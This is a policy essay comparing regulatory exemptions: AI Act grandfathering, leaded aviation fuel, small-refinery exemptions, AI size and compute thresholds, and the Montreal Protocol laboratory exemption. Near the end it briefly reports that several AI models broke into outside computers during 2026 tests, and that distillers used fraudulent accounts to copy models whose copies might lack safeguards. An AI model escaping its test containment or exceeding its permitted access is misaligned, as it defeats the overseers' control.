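One way to keep the exemption is to stop improving the system. A provider might keep an old recruitment model for years because the whole Act would apply to a more accurate or less biased one, much as Detroit Edison's better turbine blades threatened to trigger New Source Review. Competition should limit this in fast-moving markets, where customers soon abandon an outdated product. The risk is greater where customers rarely switch or where the AI is a small part of a long-lived machine such as a lift.

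The other is to divide a redesign into many small updates, none of them significant alone. Regulators can counter this by comparing the current system with the version on sale at the cut-off date, rather than with the version before the latest update. Article 111(2) seems to allow this, since it refers to significant "changes" from that date onwards. But the comparison requires records of the old version, and the Act doesn't require providers outside it to keep them.

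The meaning of "significant" is also unsettled. The Act's original recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk rules). An exempt system may never have had this assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with. Regulators would then have to rely on the rest of the definition, under which the change must affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose.

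Many AI products depend on a general-purpose model that another company runs and updates, an arrangement with no close parallel in coal. If that company replaces the model, a recruitment tool may start ranking candidates differently even though its own provider has changed nothing. Article 111(2) does not specify whether this counts as a change in the tool's design. If it doesn't, a system could keep its exemption while the component that makes most of its decisions is repeatedly replaced.

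Adapting an old AI system may also be cheaper than fitting a scrubber to an old boiler, because providers can often add testing, documentation and human oversight to existing software and spread the cost over every copy. If so, the economic case for an indefinite exemption is weaker for AI than it was for coal. The main exception is probably documenting training data, because a provider that kept poor records may be unable to reconstruct them.

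### Fixed dates for models and public authorities

The AI Act sets a fixed deadline for existing general-purpose models instead of using the modification test. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change them. The 2026 amendment did not change this deadline, as the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. No one has to decide which changes are significant, and a provider cannot avoid the rules by leaving an old model unchanged.

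However, the fixed date applies where it is probably least needed. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so few models from before August 2025 are likely to be important commercial products two years later, although people may still run weights they have downloaded. The open-ended exemption covers slower-moving products, some of which may stay in service for decades, as coal boilers and old aircraft have. American regulators made a similar mistake when they took a scheme suited to cars and applied it to diesel trucks, which last longer.

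High-risk systems intended for public authorities also have a fixed compliance date, 2 August 2030, whereas a private employer can keep using an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely. The European Parliament and Council kept that date when they postponed the rules for new systems. Authorities and their suppliers originally had four years after the general start date to bring older systems into line. They now have 32 months from the start of the rules for listed uses and 24 months from the start of the rules for products.

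## Leaded aviation fuel and dependence on an exempt product

The scope exclusion for leaded aviation fuel covers the fuel itself, so new aircraft can burn it as freely as old ones. An exemption for a coal plant, by contrast, ends when the plant wears out. American pilots still use about 180 million gallons of leaded fuel a year.

### Why aircraft engines needed lead

A piston engine compresses fuel and air before igniting them. Higher compression gives more power, but it also makes the fuel more likely to explode too early. This is called knock, and it can break engine parts in flight. Octane measures a fuel's resistance to knock, and since 1921 refiners have raised the octane of aviation fuel by adding tetraethyl lead.

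In the 1970s the industry settled on one grade, 100LL, short for 100-octane low lead. Despite the name, the specification allows up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre, so a year's supply could contain about 380 tonnes, according to the National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021). With a single grade, each airport needed only one tank, but many lower-powered aircraft whose designs allowed for lower-octane fuel came to depend on 100LL too.

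### How the law left aircraft out

The EPA removed lead from road fuel under a section of the Clean Air Act that covers fuel for motor vehicles and for "nonroad" vehicles and engines. The Act's definitions of nonroad vehicles and engines exclude aircraft, so the EPA cannot use this section to regulate fuel used only in aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates that fuel instead, and it must set standards to control an aircraft emission once the EPA decides that the emission endangers public health or welfare. Ending the exemption this way therefore requires both agencies to act, and the FAA had no duty to do so until the EPA made that decision.

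The EPA listed lead as a harmful air pollutant in 1976, but it did not publish an endangerment finding for lead from aircraft until October 2023. By then aviation fuel had become the country's largest source of airborne lead, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). The EPA said there was no evidence of a level at which lead has no effect on cognition. In earlier monitoring, it had found that airborne lead at and near airports was typically well below the national limit, but that at some airports it exceeded the limit close to where pilots test their engines before takeoff.

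The finding requires the FAA to write a fuel standard but does not itself ban leaded fuel. Almost three years later, the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) still scheduled rulemaking to start in a second phase, after fuel tests that the agency expects to finish in spring 2027.

In 2024, Congress told the FAA to facilitate the safe elimination of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030 without harming the safe and efficient operation of the fleet. It also told the agency to plan for a switch by then "to the extent practicable". Alaska, where small aircraft provide essential transport, has until the end of 2032. Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel* quotes the FAA describing 2030 as a "national deadline", but the wording of the law makes it closer to a target.

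The schedule is tight even if the tests go well. An FAA fuel specialist estimated that building a distribution network would take 18 to 24 months, so a fuel authorized in spring 2027 might not be widely available until 2029. Ryan (2026) points out in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the FAA also has not defined how much unleaded fuel, at how many airports, would count as "available".

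### Why few pilots use the unleaded fuel already on sale

About 222,000 aircraft with spark-ignition piston engines are registered in the United States, and roughly 175,000 of them actively fly. Since 2015, Swift Fuels has sold 5.8 million gallons of unleaded aviation fuel, mostly its 94-octane UL94, while American aircraft burn that much leaded fuel in twelve days.

Swift says its approvals for UL94 cover about 70 percent of the fleet. Most of the remaining aircraft have high-performance engines that need higher octane, and they fly more. The National Academies estimated in 2021 that the quarter of the fleet with the most demanding engines burned more than half of the fleet's fuel. So even if every eligible aircraft switched to UL94, more than half of the lead would probably remain.

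Most eligible aircraft have not switched either. Only 36 airports sold UL94 in early 2025, while about 3,200 sell 100LL. Owners usually have to buy an approval document from UL94's producer before using the fuel. At airports that sold both fuels in July 2024, UL94 cost an average of $0.68 a gallon more than 100LL, according to price data collected by the National Academies, even though some airports subsidized UL94.

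The extra cost of unleaded fuel per aircraft is fairly small. If three-quarters of the active fleet uses less than half of the fuel, each of those aircraft burns under 690 gallons a year on average, and the higher price would cost its owner less than $470 a year. But the owner gets little in return, apart from possible savings on spark plugs and oil changes, because most of the health benefit goes to people who live near airports. Cars were different because lead ruins catalytic converters, so each new car with a converter added to the demand for unleaded petrol.

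### Three candidates to replace 100LL

Three companies or partnerships are developing unleaded fuels with enough octane for the whole fleet. None of these fuels is a "drop-in" replacement, meaning one that meets the existing specification for 100LL. The FAA has concluded that a drop-in fuel is not feasible, so every aircraft will need at least a new fuel label, new operating information and a logbook entry. Some may also need new engine parts.

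| Fuel and producer | FAA approval, summer 2026 | Industry standard | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL, from General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Nearly all certified aeroplanes; helicopters pending | None; uses the company's own specification | Four airports |
| 100R, from Swift Fuels | About 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models | Production standard since 2025 | Limited, including several flight schools |
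| UL100, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing | None yet; expected in spring 2027 | Standard for test fuel only | Testing only |

Swift's 100R unleaded fuel has many approvals, and the total grew sharply in July 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). However, the FAA notes that these approvals cover the same aircraft that could already use UL94. They do not yet help the high-performance aircraft that most need a substitute for leaded fuel.

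Each producer of unleaded fuel supports mixing its fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none currently supports mixing it with a rival's. This gives 100LL an advantage besides its octane. A pilot on a long trip can refuel with 100LL almost anywhere, whatever is already in the tank, while a pilot using one unleaded fuel may land at an airport that sells only another.

### How the exemption became a duty to supply

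An exemption usually lets companies keep selling a product. In 2024 Congress went further and barred airports that take federal grants from restricting sales of 100LL if it was available there at any time in 2022. The FAA describes this as a duty to keep the fuel available, and the maximum penalty is $5,000 a day. The duty ends on 31 December 2030, or earlier if the airport or a fuel seller there offers an unleaded fuel that the FAA has authorized as a replacement for 100LL in nearly all piston aircraft. The unleaded fuel must also meet an industry standard or another standard the FAA accepts.

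UL94 cannot meet the first condition, so an airport with one tank can't replace 100LL with it, even if most of the airport's customers could use it. To offer both fuels, the airport has to pay for a second tank or a fuel truck. G100UL comes closer, but it has no industry standard, so an airport that wanted to rely on it would need the FAA to accept the manufacturer's own specification.

The FAA had already used older grant conditions to resist a local ban. Santa Clara County in California stopped selling 100LL at its two airports on 1 January 2022, after a study it had commissioned linked leaded fuel at one of them, Reid-Hillview, to higher blood lead levels in children nearby. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and local pilots and businesses filed a complaint in October 2022. On 24 March 2025 the FAA found that the county had breached its grant obligations and ordered it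 to plan for the return of leaded fuel. AOPA's *FAA rules avgas ban violated grant assurances* reports that the agency objected that the county favoured aircraft that could safely use unleaded fuel over those that could not.

The county argued that it had banned the sale of leaded fuel, not its use, and that pilots could bring their own or buy it at nearby airports. It estimated that the ban kept more than 800 pounds of lead out of the air in 2022, with "negligible impacts" on airport operations, according to AVweb's *FAA Grants Santa Clara Extension on Illegal 100LL Ban*.

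The ruling has not brought leaded fuel back. The county appealed in April 2025 and asked to pause the appeal while it negotiated a plan with the FAA. The FAA granted another extension that October. Britton's article for AOPA, *FAA grants Santa Clara County's request for delay*, repeats AOPA's complaint that the county is "achieving through delay what grant assurance obligations prohibit". As of August 2026, neither airport was selling 100LL, but both sold UL94 and Reid-Hillview also sold G100UL.

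### The safety case for delay

Pilots have good reason to be careful about a new fuel, since an engine failure in the air is much more dangerous than one on the road. The fleet is also old and varied. Active single-engine piston aircraft average about 50 years old, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist, so the original test data for those aircraft may be lost.

Early use has produced several warnings. In 2023, the University of North Dakota reported wear around engine valves in aircraft using UL94, and the engine maker, Lycoming, later said the fuel might contribute to the wear under certain conditions. In June 2024, the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in fuel tanks. That December, a California mechanic reported that in his tests G100UL had damaged paint and made rubber seals swell. Some pilots have also reported fuel leaks.

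George Braly, GAMI's head of engineering, told Inside Climate News that he had investigated the leaks in California, where about 150 aircraft were using G100UL. Eleven owners had reported leaks, and all but one of the aircraft had blue stains. Because 100LL is dyed blue and G100UL green, Braly concluded that the stained aircraft had leaked before they switched fuels. He also said that neither GAMI nor the FAA had found a materials problem unique to G100UL that could affect flight safety.

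The stains are good evidence of earlier leaks, but they don't show whether G100UL made the leaks worse. Finding out would require comparing these aircraft with similar ones that kept using 100LL. The FAA plans to test all three new fuels and 100LL on the same materials under identical conditions, which should help answer the question.

Local bans create a different danger, because pilots may run short of usable fuel or fill up with the wrong one. According to AVweb's *AOPA et al. Update Complaint Protesting California 100LL Ban*, AOPA cited one serious accident involving fuel starvation and two cases of misfuelling after Santa Clara's ban. Three incidents are too few to establish how much the ban raised the risk, but they support a coordinated switch rather than one made airport by airport. They are a weaker argument against setting a firm national date.

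### Three explanations for the long delay

Before 2014, industry researchers evaluated 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 unleaded blends in engines without finding a drop-in replacement for 100LL. This largely explains why high-performance aircraft still use leaded fuel, but not why so few of the other aircraft use unleaded UL94.

The cost of a second fuel system explains more of that gap. Aviation fuel makes up about 0.1 percent of the gasoline refined in the United States, and many small airports sell too little of it to pay for another tank. Jay Turner, an engineer who served on the National Academies committee, called the cost prohibitive for many airports. An airport needs two systems only while it sells both fuels. If leaded sales ended, most airports could put the replacement in their existing tank, so much of this cost comes from the exemption and the duty to supply.

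Leaded fuel sales can stay high even where an airport also sells unleaded fuel. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sold more than 1 million gallons of leaded fuel over two years despite offering an unleaded alternative. This suggests that a lack of tanks for unleaded fuel is not the only obstacle to switching, although some customers may have had engines that could not use the alternative.

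The remaining explanation is that companies have had little incentive to develop and sell a substitute while leaded fuel is legal. The FAA partly agrees, saying that without mandates, owners may lack motivation to modify their aircraft, and airports to supply a fuel with no established market. GAMI's experience is consistent with this explanation. The FAA approved its fuel, G100UL, for nearly all piston aeroplanes in 2022, and GAMI has produced more than 1 million gallons, but only four airports sell it. The reported leaks and the lack of an industry standard have probably slowed its adoption too.

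Producers had some incentive to develop unleaded fuel even before Congress set the 2030 goal, since Swift was selling it nine years earlier. At around $6 a gallon, the market is worth about $1 billion a year at the pump, but a new producer can win most of that only if 100LL leaves the market. Swift's chief executive, Chris D'Acosta, said the company's plans for 100R were a response to Congress's call to finish by 2030, which suggests that even a conditional date encourages investment.

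The FAA's schedule weakens that encouragement. The agency says that federal rules will be necessary to end the use of 100LL, but it wants some market experience with the substitutes before it starts writing the rules. Owners and airports have reason to wait for the rules before they switch. In March 2026, California's air regulator asked the FAA to start immediately (CARB, 2026). The FAA's caution is understandable, because it doesn't yet know which aircraft need modifications or whether the new fuels can mix. It could still propose a firm end date now and settle the technical standard later.

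Waiting to replace leaded fuel is also risky because the American market relies on a single supplier of tetraethyl lead, and that supplier has said it will eventually stop production. The FAA warns that turning to other potential sources could leave the country reliant on suppliers in places such as China. If tetraethyl lead ran out before a substitute was ready, aircraft that need leaded fuel would be grounded even though the exemption still allowed them to use it.

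### A test for other exemptions

When legislators exempt a product because it has no substitute, they should ask whether anyone gains by developing one while the exemption lasts. A company might gain because customers prefer the new product, because the law rewards the first one that works, or because it can expect a market after a credible end date. For most of the past 50 years, companies had little of any of these incentives to replace leaded aviation fuel. The 2024 law added a modest reward by letting an airport stop offering leaded fuel (100LL) early once it has a qualifying unleaded fuel.

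The same test applies to the late technical standards that support the EU's postponed AI rules. A provider that can sell its system without those standards has little reason to help finish them unless it expects the rules to take effect on the new dates.

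## Exemptions for small firms and small AI developers

In 2005 the US Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires refiners and importers to supply set amounts of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol, along with their petrol and diesel. Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. In August 2026 the EPA was still excusing 29 refineries from all or half of their 2025 obligations. The standard promotes a fuel rather than limiting a poison, so its history is better evidence of how size exemptions work than of what happens when a toxic hazard is left unregulated.

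### How a temporary exemption became an annual one

A refiner's renewable fuel obligation is proportional to the petrol and diesel it produces. The refiner can blend renewable fuel or buy tradable credits from companies that do, and each gallon of corn ethanol generates one credit. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, averaged over a calendar year.

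Congress provided two ways to extend the exemption beyond 2010, both based on "disproportionate economic hardship", which it did not define. If the Department of Energy found that the rule would cause small refineries such hardship, the EPA had to give them at least two more years. A small refinery could also petition the EPA "at any time" for an extension on the same ground.

In its first study, in 2009, the department found no hardship at any small refinery, because each could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told the department to study the question again and consult small refineries. In its 2011 study, the department assumed that buying credits might cost refineries more than blending fuel, and it found hardship at 14 refineries. EPA extended the exemption for those 14, then granted petitions from ten more for 2011 and nine more for 2012 (EPA, *August 31, 2026 Decisions on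 Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*, 2026).

The 2011 study scored refineries on whether the rule affected them disproportionately and on whether it threatened their viability. At first a refinery generally needed a high score on both. In late 2015 Congress directed the department to recommend a half exemption if either score was high enough. The EPA, under what it now calls "changing administration policies", granted a full exemption whenever the department recommended half. Exemptions rose from seven for 2015 to 35 for 2017, although the limit of 75,000 barrels did not change.

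The table combines the EPA's figures for 2025 with earlier ones from *Small Refinery Exemptions (SREs) under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2025), a summary by the biofuel trade group Growth Energy.

| Year of obligation | Exemptions, full or partial | Credits exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 190 million |
| 2015 | 7 | 290 million |
| 2017 | 35 | 1.82 billion |
| 2019 | 29 | 1.46 billion |
| 2020 | 24 | 770 million |
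| 2025 | 29 | 1.76 billion |

### Two failed attempts to end it

Renewable fuel producers tried to end most of the exemptions in court. They challenged three that the EPA had granted to refineries whose earlier exemptions had lapsed, and a federal appeals court agreed that a lapsed exemption could not be extended. The court thought this reading would move small refineries towards compliance over time. It would have done so quickly, because the EPA had exempted only seven refineries for 2015, so at most seven could have had the unbroken record of exemptions the court required.

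In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that an extension can follow a lapse, as when a student asks for more time after a deadline has passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021) explains that the majority relied partly on the words "at any time". The majority also doubted that Congress had wanted the exemption to end quickly, since even under the producers' reading a refinery that won an extension every year could keep its exemption forever.

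Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, argued in dissent that the majority had chosen a possible meaning of "extension" over the ordinary one. Both sides used dictionaries, other statutes and everyday speech, as SCOTUSblog's *In dispute over renewable fuels, justices unravel extensions of exemptions* points out, and both declined to guess at Congress's purpose. Congress would have settled the case if it had said in the statute whether a lapsed exemption could return.

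The other attempt came in April and June 2022, when the EPA denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries on the theory that no small refinery suffers hardship from the rule. The agency reasoned that every refiner needs credits, so the market price of fuel rises to cover the cost of the credits. By this reasoning, a refinery that buys credits recovers the expense through the higher fuel price, and one that blends its own fuel gains no advantage, because competition forces it to pass on the value of its credits as a discount.

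Two appeals courts rejected the EPA's denials. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA had considered only compliance costs, while the statute required it to consider economic hardship more broadly, and that the rule need not be the sole cause of that hardship. It also found too little evidence that each refinery recovered its full costs. A year later, the same court accepted that refiners nationally can generally pass on the cost of credits, but under its 2024 ruling this was not enough to deny an individual refinery an exemption.

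EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025) covered 175 petitions from 38 refineries, including 67 that the agency had denied in 2022. Of the 175, EPA granted 63 in full and 77 by half, denied 28 and found seven ineligible. All 29 petitions for 2019 were granted in full or by half, but the relief came about six years late, so it worked more like a refund than protection from hardship.

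The EPA decided the 34 petitions for 2025 faster, on 31 August 2026. It granted 18 in full and 11 by half, denied three and found two ineligible. Counting two smaller batches, in EPA (2025) and EPA's *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), it has granted 186 of 231 petitions since August 2025, or 81 percent. Under the simple renewal model, an exemption with an 81 percent chance of renewal each year would last about five years. But the model treats a refusal as final, and since *HollyFrontier* a refused refinery can apply again the next year.

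### Why missing information favours the refineries

Before the August 2026 decisions, fears of large exemptions had pushed ethanol credits down to $1.75 each. They rose to $2.25 just afterwards, according to Argus Media. At those prices, the exempted credits were worth between $3.1 billion and $4.0 billion, or an average of $106 million to $137 million per refinery that received an exemption.

If the price of fuel already covers the cost of credits, an exempt refinery collects the higher price without buying any, and most of that money is a windfall. If it does not, the exemption offsets a real cost. The EPA says it lacks the market-by-market data to tell which case applies to a given refinery. In its viability score, the Energy Department assumes that refineries recover nothing, which the EPA concedes probably overstates their costs. The EPA therefore resolves much of its uncertainty in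 the applicant's favour.

Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the EPA keeps its analysis of each refinery confidential. GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, came out while the EPA was denying petitions. It found that the EPA had no assurance that its decisions were based on valid information, and that neither the EPA nor the Department of Energy had set procedures for making them. The EPA also routinely missed its 90-day deadline. In five of the nine years reviewed, it took more than 200 days to decide most petitions, according to Biofuels Digest's *GAO report finds EPA and DOE policies on small refinery exemptions*.

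### Small refineries with large owners

The limit of 75,000 barrels a day applies to each refinery, not to the company that owns it. The EPA acknowledges that large multinationals own many "small refineries". The 2025 exemptions went to refineries owned by Chevron, Phillips 66, Marathon and Cenovus, among others. Delek won full exemptions for all four of its refineries. Argus Media lists their combined capacity as 310,000 barrels a day, more than four times the limit.

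A limit on each plant is defensible if the aim is to keep particular refineries open, since a large company may close an unprofitable one as readily as a small company would. It makes less sense if the aim is to help firms that cannot afford to comply.

The limit also gives owners a reason not to expand. A refinery that averages even one barrel a day over the limit becomes ineligible for the whole year, as happened to one applicant for 2025. At least five of the successful refineries have listed capacities between 73,000 and 75,000 barrels a day. Owners staying under the limit would produce this clustering, but only a comparison with refineries built before 2005 could show that the exemption caused it.

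Two bills before Congress would replace the hardship petitions after 2027. *H.R. 1346*, which the House passed narrowly in May 2026, would count production across a company and all its affiliates. A company producing under 75,000 barrels a day would get a standing 75 percent cut in its obligations, but would lose it permanently if it ever exceeded that limit. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 1346, Nationwide Consumer and Fuel Retailer Choice Act of 2025* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects that most small plants belonging to larger refiners would no longer qualify. A separate exemption for refineries about to close would have a cap on total volume, and petitions for it would be public.

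The Senate version, part of a farm bill, drops the company-wide test. It would base relief on each refinery's highest qualifying production in 2023–2025 and limit that relief to refineries that had already received an exemption and had petitioned by June 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Farm Bill Fuel Provision Could Shift Billions in Refinery Costs* (2026). The size exemption would then work much like a grandfather clause. Hayes (2026), in *Proposed Farm Bill Changes Don't Solve the Fundamental Problems*, objects that it would punish refiners that invest and expand. Both versions would make permanent a form of relief that refineries now have to seek every year.

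Small-refinery exemptions have unusually powerful opponents. Since 2020 the EPA has added the volume it expects to exempt to everyone else's obligations, so other refiners pay for it. The EPA expected to exempt 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 1.76 billion. In October it proposed to reallocate the extra 770 million, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations*. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil industry body, has joined ethanol groups in backing tighter limits on the exemption, according to OPIS's *API, Ethanol Majors Reach Legislative Deal on E15 Access, SREs*.

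Even this alliance still needs 60 votes in the Senate to pass the House bill, which also allows year-round sales of petrol with 15 percent ethanol. *US Senate faces tough vote on nationwide E15 gasoline sales expansion* (Renshaw and Cavale, 2026) describes a plan to attach the bill to a must-pass bill, with enough concessions to stop refiners from blocking it. Lobbyists were still seeking a deal in early December, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Stakeholders Push Congress for E15* (2026). Some members of Congress want the opposite, and in April Moran (2026), a Texas representative, proposed exempting every small refinery again for 2025 to 2030.

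### Lead limits for small refiners, which did end

Congress also gave small refineries looser limits on lead in petrol, which ended within about six years. Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the EPA could not require the smallest plants to average less than 2.65 grams of lead per gallon before October 1982. This figure was lower for larger plants in the scheme, decreasing in steps with size to 0.8 grams. Big refiners were limited to an average of 0.5 grams from 1980.

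In October 1982 the EPA set a common limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol and gave small refineries until July 1983 to meet it. Small refineries sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the common limit. The agency also let refineries trade lead allowances, so a small plant could buy allowances from a larger one and delay installing new equipment.

Two features of the 1977 law probably helped. The law counted a refinery as small only if its owner's total capacity was also below 137,500 barrels a day, which excluded the major oil companies. And after October 1982 the EPA could set new limits without judging hardship one refinery at a time. But lead was a proven poison with a shrinking market, since new cars needed unleaded petrol. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from how the law was written and how much from the hazard.

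### How AI laws decide who is small

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their $500 million revenue test to the previous calendar year. California includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total, so a small laboratory inside a large company can't qualify for an exemption based on its own size, the way Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery does.

However, the computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations applies to each model separately, much as the fuel rule applies to each refinery. A developer that trained four models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each would have used 3.6 times the threshold in total but would not count as a frontier developer.

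New York's original bill instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act defines a frontier model only by the amount of computation used to train it.

The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk does not depend on a developer's revenue. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the same basic duties as Google. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below that threshold, it considers the model's capabilities and number of users, among other criteria. For other AI systems, the Act mostly makes compliance easier for smaller firms instead of exempting them.

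The Digital Omnibus widened that group of firms to include small mid-caps. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as a firm with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. A small mid-cap can have up to 749 employees and €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Both definitions generally count the staff and finances of linked companies, so a multinational's subsidiary does not qualify.

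Small and medium-sized firms can now use a simpler quality management system, an option the 2024 Act gave only to the very smallest. They also have lower maximum fines. The maximum for most violations is the higher of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but for these firms it is the lower of the two. A company with €50 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €1.5 million for such a violation.

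This relief should do less damage than a full exemption, because a small firm's recruitment tool must still meet the high-risk requirements. The weaker penalty is harder to defend on that ground, since it reduces the incentive to comply without lowering the cost of compliance.

### The compliance-cost case

The best argument for size thresholds is that some compliance costs are nearly the same for every firm. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 10 to 17 percent of annual sales for a firm that sells €2 million a year, and less than 0.1 percent for one that sells €500 million.

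Small AI firms have a better claim to relief here than small refineries do, because an AI firm needs a complete quality management system whatever its size. A refinery's obligation shrinks with its output, so a plant half the size needs half as many credits.

The argument is much weaker for frontier developers, because training a frontier model is expensive. If each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and averages 40 percent of that, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. Even if a safety framework cost ten times Renda's upper estimate for a quality system, it would add under 3 percent to that cost.

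The revenue test therefore exempts some companies that can easily afford to comply. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above the threshold, it would be exempt from California's framework and internal-use duties.

### Whether revenue or compute tracks hazard

Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people use a company's products, and so to harms that grow with use. But it doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do before release, when there may be no customers. The revenue threshold also takes effect with a delay, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 keeps the lighter duties until 2028.

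Successful AI developers should at least outgrow the exemption quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. A refinery can profitably stay below 75,000 barrels a day for decades, but an AI company with a leading model has little reason to keep its revenue under $500 million.

Training compute follows capability more closely, but a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 27 months (8 × log<sub>2</sub> 10).

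In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts the base model's training at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

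Distillation is an even cheaper way to spread capability. DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1's line of reasoning models. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same base model directly by trial and error. Mathematical skill is not itself a hazard, but the method is not limited to harmless skills.

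The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but this brings distilled models hardly any closer to its threshold. If each of those examples ran to 10,000 word fragments, a model of R1's size would need about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to write them all, or one part in 17,000 of the threshold. Training the larger model took far more computation, and none of that counts towards the smaller model's total.

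Developers now treat distillation by rivals as a serious problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the complaint, also argued that the copies might lack the original models' safeguards. If so, a distilled model could be more dangerous than the larger model it was copied from, yet fall under fewer rules.

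Compute thresholds can be defended on the grounds that a distilled model has to learn from the outputs of another model, usually a larger one. New dangerous abilities are still most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, and a threshold makes developers check for them there. This is a good reason to regulate the largest models, but it doesn't justify assuming that smaller models are safe once the same abilities have spread.

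Legislators could keep the thresholds and add a capability test below them. New York's original clause on distilled models was a crude version of such a test, and the Commission's power to designate models is a more flexible one. But designation works only if the Commission learns what a small developer's model can do, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission. A short capability report from every developer above a much lower compute threshold would help provide that information, and would cost developers far less than a full safety framework.

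## Exemptions for research and contained use

Legislators usually exempt research because it involves small amounts of a hazard and produces valuable knowledge. They exempt contained use because they expect the hazard to stay inside the plant or the computer. The Montreal Protocol exempts laboratory use as research and feedstock (chemicals used up in making other chemicals) as contained use. Laboratory use has since shrunk almost to nothing, but feedstock leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The EU AI Act exempts models under development on both grounds, though in 2026 several models broke into outside computers during tests.

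### How the laboratory exemption became permanent

Environmental law creates some of laboratories' demand for ozone-depleting chemicals. EPA's *Extension of the Laboratory and Analytical Use Exemption* explains that federal and state rules require tests of air, water and soil, and that a laboratory may need a pure sample of a chemical to calibrate its equipment for these tests.

The treaty's members created a temporary laboratory exemption in 1994, with conditions that keep the amounts small. Under the American version, suppliers may sell the chemicals only in cylinders of up to three litres or glass ampoules of up to 10 millilitres. Over the next 25 years, governments repeatedly moved the expiry date and changed the list of exempt uses. The table draws mainly on EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2020) and on a list by the Ozone Secretariat (2019), the treaty's administrative office.

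| Year | What governments decided |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Excluded laboratory refrigeration equipment, cleaning of electronics, preservation of archives and sterilization |
| 1998 | Extended the exemption to the end of 2005 and asked for yearly expert reports on alternatives |
| 1999 | Removed tests for oil and grease in water, tests for tar in road materials, and forensic fingerprinting |
| 2003 | Extended the exemption to the end of 2007 |
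| 2006 | Added certain laboratory uses of methyl bromide |
| 2007 | Removed tests for organic matter in coal |
| 2009 | Extended the exemption to the end of 2014 |
| 2014 | Extended the exemption to the end of 2021 |
| 2018 | Added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder group of ozone-depleting chemicals |
| 2019 | Extended the exemption indefinitely |

The reviews worked best at the start. Within a year of asking for expert advice, governments ended the exemption for three uses that no longer needed the chemicals. In 2009 the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel listed more tests that had alternatives, but governments kept the exemption for all of them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments also let developing countries depart from the existing bans in individual cases until the end of 2010. When that date came, governments could not assess those countries' needs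 because the panel had not supplied all the information in time, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XXII/7*.

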